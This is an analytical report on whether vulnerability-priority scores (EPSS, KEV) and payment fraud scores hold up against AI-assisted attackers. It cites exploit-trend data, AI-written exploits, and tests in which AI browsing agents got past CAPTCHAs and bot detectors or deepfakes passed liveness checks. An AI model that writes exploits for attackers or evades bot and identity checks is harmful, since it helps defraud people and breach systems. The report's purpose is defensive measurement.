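The test is also weaker evidence about feasibility than its headline result suggests. The applications lacked logins, firewalls and other defences that a real system would have, and the system designed them so that each level of success was possible. Once an application was running, the agents succeeded 96.5% of the time, so there was almost no variation for any score to predict. Of the 194 failures, 179 happened because the system couldn't build the application. The flat rates across EPSS bands therefore mostly show that it was about equally easy to build tests for low-scored and high-scored flaws. Build failures depended heavily on the programming language, with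 74% of attempts failing for Rust and 6% for PHP.

All the flaws came from one existing collection of open-source web software and code libraries from 2024 and 2025. Shaikh excluded memory errors in compiled programs, which are behind many of the most serious attacks on operating systems and browsers. Shaikh also warns that the flaws in the collection may be similar to one another in difficulty. A more varied sample might have shown a relationship with EPSS.

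FORGE is relevant to flaws that attackers have ignored because exploiting them takes skilled work. A system that can trigger such a flaw for $1.50 removes much of that obstacle, so their EPSS scores will be too low until the model learns from new attacks. The low scores remain right for flaws that offer attackers little to gain. Shaikh suggests that test results could also help calibrate EPSS.

### The dispute over Anthropic's advice

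In April 2026, days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. It advises security teams to patch everything in the KEV catalog immediately, then everything above an EPSS threshold of their choice. It presents this as a way to turn thousands of open CVEs into a manageable queue, and tells teams to expect about ten times as many findings within roughly two years.

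Ramy Houssaini, Cloudflare's chief cyber solutions officer, disagreed. In CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), Houssaini called CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated" and said that EPSS relies on "lagging, 30-day historical data" while AI has cut the time to exploit a flaw to minutes. Houssaini proposes real-time defence, a kind of product Cloudflare sells, so that organisations stop attacks as they happen instead of waiting for a score before deciding what to patch.

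The 30 days in EPSS are the period it forecasts, not the history it uses, so the objection is wrong about the mechanism. The objection is right that EPSS lags, and the lag can be longer than 30 days because a model can stay in service for more than a year. In the Windows test, Mythos Preview took 31 minutes to produce its first crash and hours to produce full exploits, so on that evidence "minutes" is an exaggeration for new exploits. But hours are still short enough to make a daily score useless for the earliest attacks.

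Anthropic warns that exploits can appear within hours of a patch, and it recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. But defenders can meet that deadline only if they know the exploit exists, and if an attacker's model writes one privately, they may not find out until the first victim notices something. For exposed systems, automatic patching, which Anthropic also recommends, is safer than waiting for either an exploit or a high EPSS score.

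Michael Roytman, a co-creator of EPSS and Empirical Security's technology chief, compared EPSS to a weather forecast in the same article. Roytman said people don't hold an umbrella over their heads all the time because forecasts tell them when to bring one. That is a good reason to prioritize, but it doesn't answer the complaint that attacks may begin before EPSS predicts them. Roytman's essay *Predict, Don't Enumerate*, published by O'Reilly, argues mainly against severity scores. According to the essay, deadlines based on severity make teams spend the same effort on a vulnerability scored 9.8 that nobody exploits as on one scored 7.5 that is under active attack.

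Empirical Security's fuller response, *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, raises a different weakness. EPSS contains no information about a particular organisation's systems, such as which machines an attacker can reach or what other protections are in place. The company proposes a solution that it also sells, a local model trained on a customer's environment.

Empirical Security also sells hourly updates to the scores, which FIRST publishes once a day for free, according to the company's *EPSS Models*. Hourly updates would reduce one part of the lag that Houssaini complains about, but they wouldn't help with a model trained on old attacks or with exploits that stay private.

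Defenders who drop EPSS still have to choose what to patch. FIRST argues that users should compare EPSS with the available alternatives, not perfection. EPSS easily beat severity scores on Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data. Its advantage is greatest for the large backlog of older flaws. Real-time defences matter most in the first days after a flaw becomes public, when EPSS has the least information. Hospitals and utilities may need both EPSS and real-time defences for longer than other organisations. A hospital group's security chief told CSO Online that old hardware and software can make immediate, automated patching difficult there.

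Neither EPSS nor the KEV catalog covers flaws without a CVE, which include most flaws in a company's own software and cloud settings. CSO Online predicts that AI models will soon be able to find millions of these. EPSS can't score them, although Netskope's security chief told the publication that it could be "extremely useful" for them.

The people best placed to judge how well EPSS predicts attacks by AI have a commercial interest in the answer. More than 120 security vendors use the scores in their products, and the model's code and data are closed, partly at the request of the companies that supply attack records. A member of FIRST's own EPSS group complains, on a page from CERT/CC, that only a handful of people have access and that even group members must generally rely on the performance figures those few publish. Outsiders can't rerun the test that produced version 5's figure of 0.633,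 but they can save the daily scores and check later which flaws attackers exploited, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did for version 4.

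## What recorded attacks show about the scores

If AI attackers have made the scores too low, attackers should now be exploiting more flaws, or exploiting them sooner, and a growing share of the exploited flaws should have had low scores beforehand. Public records show reasonably well how many flaws attackers exploit and how quickly, but published counts seldom include the scores those flaws had before they were exploited.

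### More CVEs than FIRST expected

FIRST forecasts each year how many new CVEs will appear. Between January and April 2026, 20,293 appeared, 46% more than the forecast of 13,873 (Gamblin, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). In a June 2026 update, FIRST's forecasters found that the number of flaws most likely to matter had stayed flat despite this increase.

The size of the surprise depends on the baseline. Gamblin's baseline works out at 43,757 CVEs for the whole year, but FIRST's headline forecast in February was a median of 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). At the pace of the first four months, the full-year total would be about 61,000, close to FIRST's median.

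Gamblin attributed most of the excess to changes in cataloguing. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, published 4,313 CVEs in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it gave CVE identifiers to old advisories that lacked them. The security company VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin put AI-discovered flaws at less than 1% of the total and expected GitHub's growth to level off.

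Publications then accelerated. Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year (KIberblick, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In May, Gamblin's revised forecast for the full year was 65,632. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck now attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searches for flaws. Only 442 of the year's CVEs came from Anthropic, so if Bressers is right, most of the AI-assisted finds come from other companies and researchers.

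Whether this matters to defenders depends on how many of the new flaws attackers use. Gamblin calls a flaw "actionable" if it is in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score above 10%. Gamblin's model predicted that from May to December GitHub would publish 7,773 CVEs, including 47 actionable ones, and VulnCheck would publish 3,027, including 22 actionable ones. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), in which the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC summarizes FIRST's update, reports more generally that the number of such flaws stayed largely flat.

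This is weak evidence that EPSS still works, because the definition of an actionable flaw relies on EPSS. If AI attackers had begun to exploit flaws that EPSS scores below 10%, the number of actionable flaws would still look flat. Gamblin also used scores from 1 May 2026, before version 5 of EPSS replaced the older model.

The KEV catalog is a partly separate check, because CISA lists flaws based on evidence of attacks, not EPSS scores. A steady number of additions is therefore better evidence that attacks are not increasing than a steady number of high scores. But CISA confirms only a small fraction of the attacks that other organisations record, so attacks could be increasing even if CISA confirms about as many as before.

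### How many flaws attackers exploit

Other trackers find several times as many exploited flaws as CISA. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 for the first half of 2026 and puts CISA's number at 82. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in those six months. For all of 2025, Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* gives 884, while Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* gives 446.

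| Tracker | Exploited flaws in 2025 | Exploited flaws in 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 in six months | up 12% |
| Google | 127 | 141 in eight months | up 67% |
| Recorded Future | 446 | – | – |
| Flashpoint | – | 239 in six months | – |
| CISA's KEV catalog | – | 82 in six months | – |

Exploitation appears to be growing slowly in VulnCheck's data. Compared with the previous six months, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and published CVEs by 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard for exploitation data, does not use this ratio, because the number of CVEs grew partly when more organisations gained the right to issue them. If exploited flaws doubled and CVEs more than doubled, the ratio would fall, but defenders would have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

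The number of exploited flaws can also rise sharply while their share of all CVEs stays stable. KIberblick reported in November that VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%. That share of all 100,222 CVEs would be roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, far more than in 2025. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogs including VulnCheck's, had only 674 new listings by the end of August. Either exploitation rose very quickly in the autumn or the percentage describes an earlier period.

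Growth appears faster in Google's data. Its analysts counted flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, and found more in eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The increase came from attackers quickly targeting N-days, not from a wave of zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. The rise in N-day attacks is consistent with attackers using AI to study patches, as Anthropic's models did in the Windows test, but Greig reports that Google's analysts describe this explanation only as possible.

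The two sets of numbers are hard to reconcile. Garrity finds that about 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 were under attack within 31 days, almost the same as in comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If AI had made N-days much easier to exploit, this number should have risen. Google tracks far fewer flaws, so a few dozen extra cases change its total a lot. The extra cases might also be more serious, since VulnCheck's list includes many flaws in WordPress plugins, which are small add-ons for websites.

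Neither count is broken down by score, so even Google's increase wouldn't show that the scores rank flaws badly. It would show that only if the extra attacks fell disproportionately on low-scored flaws.

Flaws found with AI don't seem unusually dangerous so far. Garrity compiled 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Of the 23,019 flaws that Anthropic's model reported, 126 had become published CVEs by mid-2026 and attackers had exploited one. These figures cover flaws that AI helped find, whether or not the attackers used AI. For example, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. Google's account doesn't establish whether any of the six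 used AI.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

The time between disclosure and attack is shrinking on most measures, but the data don't point clearly to AI. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers exploited on or before publication day also fell over the same period, from 29% to 23%, about the same as in 2024.

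An attacker who could turn a patch into an exploit within hours would mostly add to the number of flaws exploited in the first days and weeks. But the number exploited in the first month barely changed, so the shorter median time to exploitation seems to come mainly from flaws first exploited after more than a month. Part of the reason could be that there are more new CVEs to attack, since a surge in publications makes the average exploited flaw newer even if attackers work no faster.

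Mandiant, now part of Google, measures time to exploit from the release of the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean for 2025 at about minus seven days, so on average, attacks began about a week before the fix was released. In 2018 the figure was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's mean can be negative while VulnCheck's median is 80 days because a few zero-days that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can pull a mean down a long way.

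This decline began years before AI models could write useful exploits. AI-assisted study of patches can't explain a negative number either, because an attacker can't study a patch that doesn't exist yet. AI could help attackers find more zero-days, but Google's counts of exploited zero-days show no upward trend, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Attacks can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. This closer cooperation produced a larger speed-up than any in the data on exploits.

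### Breaches that begin with an exploited flaw

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the change to AI, which it says has accelerated attacks "from months to hours".

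The dates make that link doubtful. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, so the latest of them came about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mandiant found a similar share, 32%, in its own investigations for 2025, but exploits had already been the most common way in for the previous five years in its records. A change that appears in one company's data but not in another's may partly reflect which victims each company hears about.

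Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when "breaches were the direct result of AI" and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Mandiant did see attackers using AI inside networks they had already entered. For example, some malware used AI tools on a victim's machine to look for configuration files. Using AI this way may make a breach worse without affecting how accurately a score predicted the break-in.

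Both reports are too old to test the scores against the models of 2026. If Verizon keeps the same schedule, its next report will be the first to cover several months when such models existed. For much of that time, however, only approved organisations had access to the best ones.

### Exploits built by AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used open-source tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but no mass attack is known to have happened. Their own mistakes probably prevented much of the damage. Google also told the software's maintainers, who released a fix, and The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* reports that Google takes credit for stopping the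 campaign.

The flaw in this case was unknown to defenders, so it had no CVE for CVSS or EPSS to rate. The same would have been true if a person had written the exploit, so the case is not evidence against the vulnerability scores. It does suggest that writing the exploit was not the only difficult part of the attack.

The case Google described in November went further, because the attackers' AI system found and exploited flaws without human approval at that stage. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly adopting systems of several AI agents that work together, to move faster through an intrusion. In six months, the public record went from an exploit that probably failed to a system used against real targets. These cases show that AI attackers exist outside the laboratory, but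 they are too few to explain a change in counts that run to hundreds of flaws a year.

### Whether criminals need more exploits

One explanation for the modest numbers is that criminals already had enough exploits. In *Mythos Preview vs VM Reality* (Grossman, 2026), Jeremiah Grossman, whose company Root Evidence sells vulnerability scanning, makes this argument about attackers who are after money. These criminals find an exposed system with a known flaw, get in and turn the access into money, usually within one to three days. They choose exploits that work reliably on many machines, and they have little reason to replace them with new ones that the model could find.

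Grossman divides such a campaign into nine steps, from choosing targets to reusing the method, and expects AI to have a low impact on five and a medium impact on four. The impact on writing exploits is medium, because AI can make it faster, especially for new flaws. The impact on gaining higher privileges is low, since intruders can often rely on reused passwords or badly configured systems instead of exploits. If that is right, many criminals would rarely need the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for about $2,000 each.

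Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that cheap models change which targets are worth attacking. Attackers could look for thousands of easy-to-find flaws in products with only thousands of users each, instead of one hard-to-find flaw in a product with millions. They also expected models to make each victim more profitable, because a model can read stolen files and work out what they are worth to their owner. In one of their tests, a model searched a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron and found highly sensitive personal information without human help. They conceded that some of the attacks they considered were still too expensive in 2025, but expected falling prices to change that.

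The disagreement is mainly about what limits criminals now. Grossman writes that they "already have more targets than they can process". If processing is the limit, an AI that handles the victims could increase the number of attacks even if nobody writes another exploit. Grossman replies, in effect, that criminals have already automated the scanning and standardised the extortion, so AI would add only speed. This is plausible for ransomware against large companies, but less convincing for small victims, whom criminals may ignore because each one takes too much attention for too little money.

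The current ranking of flaws stays useful if criminals use AI to attack more victims through the same proven flaws, because those flaws already have high EPSS scores or appear in the KEV catalog. If criminals move to neglected products, more attacks will hit flaws that look safe in past attack data. Defenders would then need new scores as well as faster patching.

So far the attack records fit Grossman's account somewhat better. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew much more slowly than the supply of flaws, and its count of early attacks didn't grow at all. Rapid7, another security company, found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 needed no action by a user, up from 53% a year earlier, as one would expect from attackers who care about scale.

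A third of the newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 were in website content management systems, a larger share than in the past, and many of these were in WordPress plugins. This could support Carlini and colleagues, because plugins are the kind of small product that cheap labour would make worth attacking. However, companies that specialise in WordPress security report many of these attacks, so the category is unusually closely monitored. Nothing in VulnCheck's data indicates that AI was involved.

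Grossman's argument also doesn't cover spies, who may want a particular organisation's secrets and so can't move on to an easier victim. A new exploit can be very useful to them, even if criminals have plenty of old ones.

### What the records miss

Investigators can't always tell how an intruder got in. Mandiant describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that let attackers stay inside networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of the break-in was gone by the time anyone discovered the intrusion. The attackers installed BRICKSTORM on network equipment that usually can't run detection software. Groups that behave this way are also the most likely to want exploits nobody else has.

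Counts of exploited flaws depend heavily on who is looking for attacks. Six organisations together were the first to report 267 of the 495 exploited flaws VulnCheck counted, and CISA was first for only 19. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attacks on 61 of the flaws, but only 12 of those had entered the KEV catalog. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts change as past incidents come to light and may not include every case.

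Much of the evidence also predates the surge in CVEs. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of 2026. Comparing that count with CVE.ICU's mid-November total shows that about 40% of the year's CVEs had been public for less than eleven weeks. The median time from publication to exploitation is 80 days, so many attacks on them would not have happened yet. Garrity gives the same warning about the first-half figures and expects it to take time to tell whether exploitation will follow the growth in CVEs.

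Some flaws will never appear in these records because nobody will register them as CVEs. This is already true of most flaws in companies' in-house programs, and APNIC describes FIRST's concern that it will also be true of flaws in software that AI writes on demand for a single use. If AI makes such neglected software profitable to attack, as Carlini and colleagues predict, attacks could increase while VulnCheck and CISA record little change.

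Whether an attacker used AI is even harder to establish. A finished exploit works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a victim's logs normally show only what the exploit did. In the May case, Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook formatting and a severity score the model had made up. A more careful criminal could have removed both, so cases identified this way will tend to involve careless attackers.

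AI companies have better evidence, because they can see what their customers ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the techniques used by malicious users whom Anthropic investigated, and Anthropic shared some of the results with Verizon for its DBIR. But Anthropic can observe only the misuse it detects on its own models. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on a private machine leaves no records with any provider. Recorded Future agrees that attackers already use AI to speed up parts of their work but says the precise effect on exploitation times is hard to quantify.

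Researchers could test the scores without knowing who wrote each exploit. They could record every flaw's scores soon after publication and check each quarter what share of newly exploited flaws had been rated low. A rising share would mean the scores were getting worse at ranking, whatever the cause. Martinuz and Ceravolo did something close to this, but their sample for early 2026 contained only 11 flaws. VulnCheck's longer list would give researchers far more cases, including many that CISA never confirmed.

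## Fraud scores and the assumption that automation looks different from people

Payment companies learn about many of their scoring mistakes when customers dispute charges they didn't make. Security teams that rank vulnerabilities don't get such steady feedback. But many fraud scores also assume that software behaves differently from a person, which CVSS and EPSS don't. That assumption is weakened by AI attackers that type, click and talk like customers, and by honest customers who shop through an AI agent, a model that operates a web browser.

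### What goes into a fraud score

The payment company Stripe uses a model to score each card payment from 0 to 99, based on hundreds of factors and data from all the businesses in its network. In Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more high risk. By default, Stripe allows elevated-risk payments and blocks high-risk ones. The model also learns from merchants, who can mark a payment as fraudulent when they refund it. Stripe doesn't present the score as a percentage, so outsiders can't check its calibration.

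Fraud scores can draw on several kinds of evidence, and each reflects some expectation about the criminal.

| Evidence | What the system checks | Why it helps against people and simple scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction history | Whether the amount, shop and place fit the customer's past | A thief rarely knows the customer's habits |
| Device | Browser version, screen size, fonts and other settings | Criminals reuse machines, and scripts often run in unusual browsers |
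| Speed and repetition | How many attempts come from one card, account or device | One person can make only a few attempts at once |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | Simple scripts don't move like people |
| Identity check | Whether a live face matches an identity document | A convincing impersonation takes effort |

A bot score overlaps with a fraud score because it estimates whether a website's visitor is human. Cloudflare sells one that combines several detection engines, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's reCAPTCHA analyses signals such as cursor movements, cookies and device history. A website can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

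Remote identity checks usually have two parts, and an applicant must pass both. One compares the face on camera with the photo on a document. The other, liveness detection, looks for signs that the camera is filming a real person at that moment. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the two as separate yes-or-no tests.

### What a threshold costs

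Anyone who uses a fraud score has to choose the score at which to block a payment. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* lists three settings for merchants, from "Maximize protection" to "Maximize revenue". Stripe has also published rough performance ranges for a related score for card issuers, on a page it now marks as deprecated. The table applies the midpoints of those ranges to a million payments of equal size and assumes that the issuer declines every payment the score flags.

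| Priority | Payments declined | Fraudulent | Genuine | Share of all fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing fraud | 650 | about 80 | about 570 | 25–30% |
| Balance | 300 | about 50 | about 250 | 20–25% |
| Approving payments | 150 | about 40 | about 110 | 10–15% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest stops about 40 more fraudulent payments and turns away about 460 more genuine customers. Even the strictest setting misses at least 70% of the fraud. These figures come from Stripe, the vendor, which offers them only as directional guidance, but the pattern follows from how rare fraud is. They imply that two or three payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, so a score can classify nearly every customer correctly and still block more honest payments than fraudulent ones.

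### Human effort and its price

Most of this evidence becomes less useful if convincing impersonation becomes easy or if one criminal can run many attempts at once. Face swapping already takes only minutes to set up, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026). Bot checks are also based on the assumption that automated traffic is inherently suspicious. This was never entirely true, since search engines also visit websites automatically, but until recently few honest customers sent software to a checkout page.

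Before AI, criminals could get around the limits of their own time by using other people's. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes cryptocurrency investment scams run largely by organised groups in Southeast Asia, which use trafficked people as forced labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Fayolle and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", where poorly paid workers solve puzzles for bots. An AI model is therefore an alternative to cheap human labour as well as to a lone criminal's time. However, Fayolle and colleagues note that AI agents cost more to run than traditional scripts, which for now restricts their large-scale use to well-resourced groups.

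As AI agents spread, fraud scores can fail in two opposite ways. An AI attacker that resembles a customer gets a low score, and the fraud goes through. A customer whose agent buys a train ticket may get a high score because software did the clicking, and the seller loses a legitimate sale. Changing the threshold can't fix both, because a stricter one catches more of the disguised fraud but also blocks more legitimate customers' agents.

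### AI agents against bot checks

Researchers have measured the first error mainly on test websites. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues, most at the French research institute Inria, put several defences in front of their own sites, including reCAPTCHA v3, Cloudflare's Turnstile and a puzzle CAPTCHA. They asked six AI agents to visit and fill in a form. Two, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, although Claude for Chrome failed the puzzle CAPTCHA when it ran on a different model.

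AI doesn't explain all of these failures. Three automation tools with no AI also passed reCAPTCHA v3. They failed when Turnstile or the puzzle CAPTCHA presented a challenge, because nobody had programmed them to deal with it, whereas the successful agents could work out what to do. The tests also ran from a university network with a good reputation, which led at least one of Cloudflare's free defences to let even crude scripts through. A criminal on a less trusted network might be blocked more often.

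A system trained to recognise the same agents did so easily. When Fayolle and colleagues combined network and browser data, their classifier identified the type of visitor with 99.3% accuracy. They also found that "stealth" modes often made agents easier to spot. But all the human visits came from the team's own two laptops, so the result is weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary customer for a bot. A shop that wrongly rejected even 0.7% of a million genuine payments would block 7,000 of them, about 12 times as many as Stripe's strictest setting in the table.

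Behaviour can also distinguish agents from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. People typed more slowly and less regularly than the agents, and a classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated all the groups almost perfectly. When it was tested on a task left out of its training data, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser data raised the score to at least 0.93.

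A behavioural classifier also needs time to observe the visitor. Wang and colleagues' classifier reached its best accuracy after about three minutes, roughly as long as the agents usually took to finish a task. With browser data, it needed about one minute. The agents were ordinary products that did not actively try to hide, and Wang and colleagues expect future agents to behave more like people.

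Detectors that must choose between "human" and "bot" can misclassify a visitor that resembles both. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three labelled 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions human, and the fourth labelled none human. After the team added "agent" as a third category, its classifiers identified every agent session.

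Choudhary and colleagues, some of whom work for a security company, blame the detectors' errors on the lack of a separate category for AI agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because one detector with only two labels caught every agent, although the team considers that result coincidental and brittle. The error rates also depend on the training data. The detectors were trained on simulated bot sessions, and the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, not doing the agent's tasks. The improved classifiers detected traces of the software that controlled the browser, not signs of AI reasoning, so an agent that uses different software might evade them.

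None of the three teams tested Cloudflare's paid bot score or a bank's fraud score. A bank can also use information that a single web visit doesn't show, such as years of account history. An agent that passes for human in the browser could still get a high fraud score for sending an unusual amount to a new recipient.

Benchmarks of CAPTCHAs are less favourable to AI agents than the Inria test. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved an average of 93.3% of puzzles across 20 modern types, and every agent fell far short. *HLL* (2026) found eight leading agents still unreliable, with success rates that varied sharply between puzzle types and dropped further when the system checked how they had reached an answer. Fayolle's agents had an easier test because they faced a few common products at default settings. A website could switch to harder puzzles, but people already fail about one attempt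 in 15 on the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*, and some would give up and shop elsewhere.

### Identity checks against synthetic faces

Public tests of identity checks are smaller than those of bot detection. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* assumes that an attacker's generated face can copy any requested movement in real time, which would defeat both face matching and liveness detection. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested part of that assumption by requesting randomly chosen gestures in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with real-time face swaps. Some gestures made the swaps easier to detect, while others helped little or not at all. Companies often choose these gestures by intuition, so some companies may be using gestures that inconvenience customers without stopping attackers.

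An earlier simulation in *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) also had mixed results. A deepfake video passed a liveness check but failed a test that examined traces left by the camera. The researchers wrote the liveness check themselves, and it mainly looked for blinking and eye movements, so its failure isn't evidence about the products banks buy. Neither experiment measured the error rate of a bank's deployed system.

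UK loss figures do not show synthetic identities overwhelming banks. Card identity fraud fell from £61.5 million in 2024 to £54 million in 2025, according to FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*. FICO, which sells fraud scores, credits the UK with good progress against AI-made identities. Criminals may also have moved to something more profitable, since other types of fraud grew.

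### Official fraud figures

The UK banking industry separates fraud in which a criminal makes the payment from fraud in which the victim makes it, which is called authorised push payment fraud. The main figures come from the trade body UK Finance, as reported in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. The figure for online purchases with stolen card details comes from Computer Weekly.

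| Type of UK fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal makes the payment | £703.4 million | down 5% |
| – online purchases with stolen card details | £423.5 million | up 3% |
| Victim makes the payment | £576.4 million | up 19% |

The faster-growing type of fraud is hard for a score to catch, whoever runs the scam, because the real customer logs in from the usual device, types in the usual way and passes the identity check. If AI makes it easier to write persuasive messages or imitate a relative's voice, fraud can rise without any software having to pass for human at the bank. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* mentions a $25 million transfer made after a deepfake of a chief financial officer convinced someone on a video call.

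Losses from payments made by criminals fell, but the consumer organisation Which? reports that the number of cases rose by 11%. The average loss per case therefore fell by about 14%. Which? suggests that criminals may be choosing smaller payments to avoid the banks' notice, which people can do without AI. Thefts would also be expected to become smaller and more frequent if AI let criminals make more attempts for the same effort. In informal feedback to Open Banking (2026), UK firms described fraud as becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

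European figures show a similar shift towards tricking the payer. The EU's banking regulator and the European Central Bank reported that payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while staying near 0.002% of the value of all transactions (EBA, 2025). Payments that used strong authentication, which requires more than a card number or password, generally had less fraud. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require such authentication. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on bank transfers, mainly because of scams that tricked them into making the payment themselves. These figures end in 2024, before most of the agents in the tests above were available.

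The FBI's 2025 report was its first to count AI-related complaints separately. The FBI received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. The difference may come from the type of crime rather than from AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where victims tend to lose large sums anyway.

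The true total is probably higher, because the FBI's count depends on complaints that mention AI, as PPC Land notes, and many victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. The count has only one year of data, so it can't show a trend. It covers complaints of all kinds and doesn't show how any bank scored the payments.

No payment company, bank or regulator appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of a deployed fraud score, such as the share of fraud it missed in 2024 and in 2026. Without one, nobody can tell whether AI has caused a distribution shift large enough to harm these scores. Stripe may be able to produce such a figure, because it changes the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform, including how many genuine payments they flag. Even then, a disputed charge wouldn't show whether a person or an AI model entered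 the card number.

### Honest agents and how to recognise them

There is even less public data on the opposite error, in which a score rejects a customer's AI agent. ETCentric's *Visa Intros Agentic Shopping Protocol as AI Shopping Surges* quotes a warning that systems built to block automated traffic may accidentally block legitimate AI shoppers, but gives no rate. Even a low rate would matter. If honest AI agents made 1% of the million payments in the Stripe example, and the score wrongly declined one in a hundred of them, that would add 100 declined customers, almost as many as the loosest setting turns away in total. These mistakes are also hard to learn from, because a blocked purchase never becomes a completed, undisputed one.

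Payment networks have responded with ways for agents to identify themselves. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. An approved agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, which the merchant checks. Visa says this lets merchants distinguish legitimate agents from "nefarious bots or web crawlers". Web Bot Auth, a more general scheme for websites, uses the same kind of signature. With such signatures, a fraud system could treat automation as one fact about the customer instead of a reason for suspicion.

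But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues found that several of the seven agents they tested don't do it. Criminals have no reason to sign, and honest operators may have little reason to if identifying their agents gets them blocked. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots on a site and sent all seven agents to it. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so they probably recognised it because it identified itself. They should have fully blocked the other six as well.

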